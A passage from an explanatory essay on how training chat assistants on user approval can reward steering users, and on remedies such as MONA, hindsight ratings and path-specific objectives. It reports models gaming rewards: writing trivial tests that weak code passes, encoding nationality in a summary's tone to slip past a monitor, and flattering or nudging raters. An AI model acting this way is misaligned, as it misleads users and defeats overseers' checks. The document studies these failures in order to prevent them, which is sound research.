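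The mood experiments weaken this reply, because a flattering assistant would also use praise and empathy, and a user who trusts the model more may judge its answers less strictly. But the argument depends on users in a better mood giving the same answer a higher rating, which neither Wang's team nor Zhu's tested. This effect is more plausible for mood than for political opinions, because changing someone's view of a tax would seldom make them like the assistant's recipes more.

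A second reply is that raters may penalize pressure, which would teach a model to avoid it. The study of companion apps partly supports this. Intention to quit rose sharply after the coercive and needy lines, so training a system to keep its users for months would create an incentive to drop them. But the hint, which prolonged the conversation most, did not raise intention to quit, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

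Low ratings therefore seem likely to remove crude tactics and leave mild ones, much as Williams and colleagues' filter removed false claims of success and left the nudging. The evidence comes only from people who imagined an app after reading one exchange. Someone who saw the same hint every evening might come to resent it, and their later ratings could then discourage it. The loss of accuracy is harder for raters to correct, because they can mark down a false claim only if they notice it is false.

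The third reply is that a model may persuade well when asked to but never try to otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, and *RLVER* instructed the model to improve its friend's mood. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet gives no such instruction.

Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 percentage points in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, the stage that includes preference training. They estimate that using a hundred times as much computation to train a model would add only about 3.2 points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to show which part of post-training was responsible, or whether approval ratings contributed. The March version came before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Both versions were instructed to persuade, so the difference provides some evidence about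 ability but doesn't show that either would try to persuade unasked.

Williams and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence against this reply. Their models were trained on users' approval ratings and learned to nudge users, even though persuasion itself wasn't rewarded. A model can therefore learn to persuade without being asked if persuasion earns higher ratings. However, the result depended on simulated users who rewarded bad advice, and it doesn't show that skills learned from requests to persuade carry over to other conversations.

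Wang's and Zhu's teams checked whether their training had damaged mathematics, coding or instruction following, but these tests can't detect a new habit of steering users. A more direct test would give ordinary requests to a model trained to improve users' mood, with no mention of feelings in its instructions. Some of the requests would be ones where good advice is unwelcome. If the model warned the café owner about the rent less often than the original model did, the trained skill would have carried over to ordinary requests.

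## Ways to train for good conversations without rewarding influence on the rater

A developer who wants an assistant to ask good questions, but not to soften up its users, can adjust how far ahead the judge looks when rating a response and how far back training carries the resulting reward. These two horizons are easy to confuse, because lengthening either one makes training more "long-term", but a developer can set them separately:

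| | Reward stays with the response | Reward also reaches earlier responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge considers only the response itself | InstructGPT with hurried labelers | the sum of a user's ratings over a conversation |
| Judge considers later consequences | approval given with foresight | one verdict on a finished conversation |

Cross-turn incentives arise in the right-hand column. Most proposed remedies change one of the two horizons and leave the other alone.

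### Approval with foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the judge's foresight but stop reward from travelling back. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method turns the old idea of an approval-directed agent into a training procedure. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the response *y* that maximises

$$r(x_t, y) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s>t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r(x_s, y_s)\Big]$$

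while MONA favours the one that maximises

$$r^I(x_t, y) + r^A(x_t, y)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, a judge's estimate of how much the response improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge may think as far ahead as she likes but must not see what happened after the response.

In the café-costs example, the user rated a guess 0.5 and a question about the rent 0.3. Under MONA, training would go like this:

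1. The policy writes the question.
2. The judge reads the conversation up to and including the question. She expects the answer to make good advice possible, so she adds 0.6. For a guess, she would have added only 0.1.
3. Training reinforces the question according to its total of 0.9, against 0.6 for the guess.
4. The user replies and the policy writes its next response, which gets a score of its own. None of that score goes back to the question.

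The same judge can add 0.4 to the warning about the lease and nothing to the empty reassurance, which brings their totals to 1.0 and 0.5. The policy then learns both to ask and to warn, which it could not do in those examples under any value of γ. This depends on the judge caring more about the user's money than about the user's next rating.

### Three tests without a user

MONA aims to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and takes at least two steps. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same step-by-step rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. The experiments with exploitable simulated users lacked this control.

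In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that trivial code could pass. When asked for a function that sorts numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

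In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality there. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Each correct decision earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher. Its summaries never named the applicant's nationality, but they described English applicants in a more doubtful tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and the model used the tone in its decisions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

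The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking, while MONA ended with no reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

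These are good demonstrations that carrying reward back to earlier steps can produce a strategy that rewarding each step separately does not. None of the environments has a user whose mood or opinions can change, so we can only infer how much MONA would reduce steering in a chat assistant. The closest parallel is the loan summary, where an early message looks harmless to a monitor but helps the model earn more reward later.

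### How approval can let the incentive back in

MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each one to the question about the rent.

| Basis of the approval | In the café conversation |
|---|---|
| the judge predicts how she would finish the task herself | would knowing the rent help her to advise? |
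| the judge predicts how useful the step is if the model carries on | would it help the model? |
| a stronger predictor makes the forecast | a research team or a prediction market estimates the benefit |
| the judge actually finishes the task | she continues the conversation and scores the result |
| the model finishes the task in a simulation | it continues with a simulated user |
| the real outcome | the conversation runs its course and its result becomes the approval |

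The last row is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name. CollabLLM's simulated continuations fit the second-to-last row, and Jiang and colleagues' learned forecast nearly fits the last row.

To test this danger in the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the decision after each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The trained model couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. Similarly, a chat developer can't remove the incentive to flatter just by having another model write the rest of the conversation, because flattery still earns credit if it makes the simulated user more generous to whoever speaks next.

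### What MONA costs

MONA needs a judge who can foresee where a response leads. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would get. If the approval equals the future reward some expert would get, the trained model does at least as well as that expert. Real judges will have less foresight than these results assume. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval did worse when training was fully myopic, and did well only when actions were also credited with rewards from more of the later steps.

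Heath's experiments replace the perfect judge with simple learned classifiers. The best run showed no reward hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack the reward. Training was also very short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. The result suggests that a good judge is harder to build than the rest of the method.

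Under MONA, the model won't learn useful steering that the judge doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a move that looked like a blunder to top players until later, move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. A therapist's odd question that helps three turns later would earn nothing extra unless the judge saw its point. The judge's mistakes also last longer. If the judge overrates questions, the model learns to ask too many, and people's growing irritation lowers only the scores of the later responses.

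MONA does nothing about deception within one response, such as a plausible argument that persuades the judge the response will do good. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy in individual responses. A model trained with it may still use a multi-step strategy that it learned by imitation.

A compromise is to credit each action with rewards from only the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, lengthening this horizon first made the agent better at the task and then led it to hack. When the hack needed more steps, a longer horizon was safe. The compromise helps if the harmful strategy takes longer than the useful one. In chat, flattery and a clarifying question can both raise reward in the next turn, so no intermediate horizon would let training reward the question without also rewarding the flattery.

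In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers of current systems probably didn't need MONA and should first improve their monitoring. They designed MONA for strategies that a monitor can't recognise, like the nudging that got past Williams and colleagues' filter.

### Rating after the consequences

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) starts from the weakness that MONA doesn't fix. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge who must predict the consequences of advice may base the prediction on the advice itself. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to like it and rates the conversation highly. Predicting further ahead from the same false claim would only make the judge more confident in the wrong rating.

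Their remedy is to ask for the rating later. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A "world model", which is another language model, then reveals what happened, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. Only then does the customer rate the service. The difference comes down to whose beliefs fill in the future. Write *U*(*s*) for the benefit the user can expect if the true state of the world is *s*. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

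$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{user's beliefs}}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{world model}}[U(s)]$$

The assistant's words can change the user's beliefs, but they can't affect the world model as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. The assistant therefore gains nothing by lying about televisions, even though the world model may be wrong about them.

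Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give shopping, restaurant and course advice, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. In the shopping task, they scored the user's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, simulated users rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their real benefit was −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, which were given after seeing simulated outcomes, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the real benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was 0.12 when the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes instead of a 70-billion-parameter model.

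They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, chose from a few set questions to ask the assistant about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant once before buyers learned whether the product was suitable and once after. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
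|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants equally at first, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. The study is strong evidence about false expectations in a simple purchase, where whether the advice was good depends on one fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes would need more elaborate simulation.

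The length of the simulation matters too. Liang and colleagues show that if each step's benefit lies between 0 and 1, stopping after *N* steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. Here γ discounts the user's own future benefits and doesn't carry reward between responses. With γ at 0.9, the possible error is about 3.1 points after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, out of a possible ten. RLHS therefore doesn't reward steering for benefits that arrive after the simulation ends, or in a form that the world model doesn't show. For example, a tutor's hard question may seem only to annoy the student if the simulation stops before the exam.

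The theory also assumes that the user's underlying preferences are fixed. Hindsight corrects a customer's mistaken belief about a television, but it wouldn't correct Bob, who looks back on his conversion to conspiracy theories with approval. It also doesn't make the rater less lenient, because the person who learns the outcome is the same one the assistant has been winning over.

### Can one method have both?

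Farquhar and colleagues explicitly disagree with RLHS. They expect hindsight feedback to reward multi-step strategies, as the frozen decision-maker did in the loan environment. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would rather use foresight and address sycophancy in other ways, such as helping judges evaluate single responses. RLHS shows the judge what happens after a response because a response can mislead someone who has to guess its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues worry more that a model trained on consequences can find ways of producing them that nobody understands, so MONA shortens the horizon over which the model is rewarded.

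Simply combining the two doesn't give the protection of both, because a judge who has seen a simulated continuation will let the later turns affect her score. The harm depends on what she sees in the continuation. If she sees the user's next rating, the model again has an incentive to make the user rate generously. If she sees only whether the television met the requirement, the model is mostly rewarded for getting the user to buy the right one, although making the user feel guilty could achieve that as well as honest advice could.

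A more promising combination would use hindsight to teach the judges, who could study how other models' conversations turned out and then rate the policy's responses without seeing the outcomes. This might improve their forecasts without rewarding the policy directly for outcomes, but neither paper tests it. The approach carries a risk that Farquhar and colleagues describe for prediction markets. In the loan environment, traders could notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the judge would then approve the summary without knowing why. Judges who learned that flattered users give high ratings could similarly approve flattery, so the outcomes they study shouldn't be ratings.

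### Cutting the path through the user's state

MONA removes all the credit that an earlier response could get from a later rating, although only some of that credit is objectionable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022) propose removing only the objectionable part. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and a user's mood or leniency could be another.

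In a conversation of two turns, the first response can affect the second rating along two paths:

$$\text{first response} \to \text{facts the user supplies} \to \text{second response} \to \text{second rating}$$

$$\text{first response} \to \text{user's state} \to \text{second rating}$$

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, gives the rule for reading such diagrams: a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. MONA cuts every path from a response to later ratings, while a path-specific objective cuts only the path through the user's state.

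It does this by calculating the second rating as if the user were in the state that some default response would have left them in. Let *S* be the facts the user supplies, *Z* the user's state and $\bar{y}$ the default response. In place of $r_1 + \gamma\, r_2\big(S(y_1), Z(y_1)\big)$, training maximises

$$r_1 + \gamma\, r_2\big(S(y_1),\, Z(\bar{y})\big)$$

In the lease example, the second rating was 0.9 after reassurance and 0.5 after a warning, entirely because of the user's mood. If a neutral default response would have led to a rating of 0.7, both options get 0.7 for the second turn. The warning then wins on the first rating, 0.6 to 0.5, whatever the value of γ. The question about the rent keeps its later rating of 0.9 because that rating came from the facts. With γ at 0.9, asking still beats guessing by 1.11 to 0.86, as before.

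The model can still respond to a user's state without having an incentive to cause it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream quickly. When a person blocks the short path, the ordinary agent pushes them into the river. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round, but it uses the short path if the person has fallen in by accident.

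They also returned to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as a fair reward for good service. Three ways of estimating the default state slowed the drift in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. None of these methods stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the side effects of its ordinary behaviour are harmless.

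To use the method, a developer has to draw the causal diagram, decide which parts of a person are delicate, observe those parts at least roughly, and predict how they would have developed after the default response. Beyond a single step, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note, she can't learn the effects she needs from experiments alone. No experiment can show how a user who heard the question would react in the mood that a different response would have caused. A simulator can calculate that reaction, so simulated users with an explicit emotion score, like those of Wang's and Zhu's teams, seem the natural place to try the method. Even there, the text would reveal the user's mood along with the facts, as when a user states the rent in an irritable message.

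The objective also removes credit for improving anything treated as delicate. If mood is delicate, a model gets no credit for calming a frightened user, even if this helps them describe their symptoms. If beliefs are delicate, a tutor gets no credit for improving a student's understanding.

### Outside judges and borrowed histories

A simpler way to reduce the reward for influencing the user's state is to have someone outside the conversation rate it. This rater reads the whole conversation and scores it against what the user wanted at the start, as the language-model judges did in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Every response still receives credit, so the model can be rewarded for asking a good question, but the user's generosity no longer determines the score.

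This protection is incomplete because the user's mood can still affect the score if the judge takes a grateful last message as proof of good advice. Instructions to the judge can have the same effect, as when Lang and colleagues' judge looked for students who felt comfortable. The policy can also learn to impress the judge over several turns, the kind of strategy MONA was designed to prevent. The judge should therefore have facts to check, such as the rent and the likely takings, and a record of the user's goal from before the conversation. An outside judge may also fail to reward useful steering that only the user could appreciate. For example, a conversation that seems slow and indirect to an outsider may have given a grieving person the patience they needed.

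A more drastic method is to take the conversation history from another model and score only the policy's next response, which removes cross-turn credit altogether. Having another model write the turns after the response doesn't help, as the loan experiment showed. With this method, the policy can learn to use an answer about the rent that another model's question obtained, but it learns to ask the question itself only if the judge values the question before the answer arrives.
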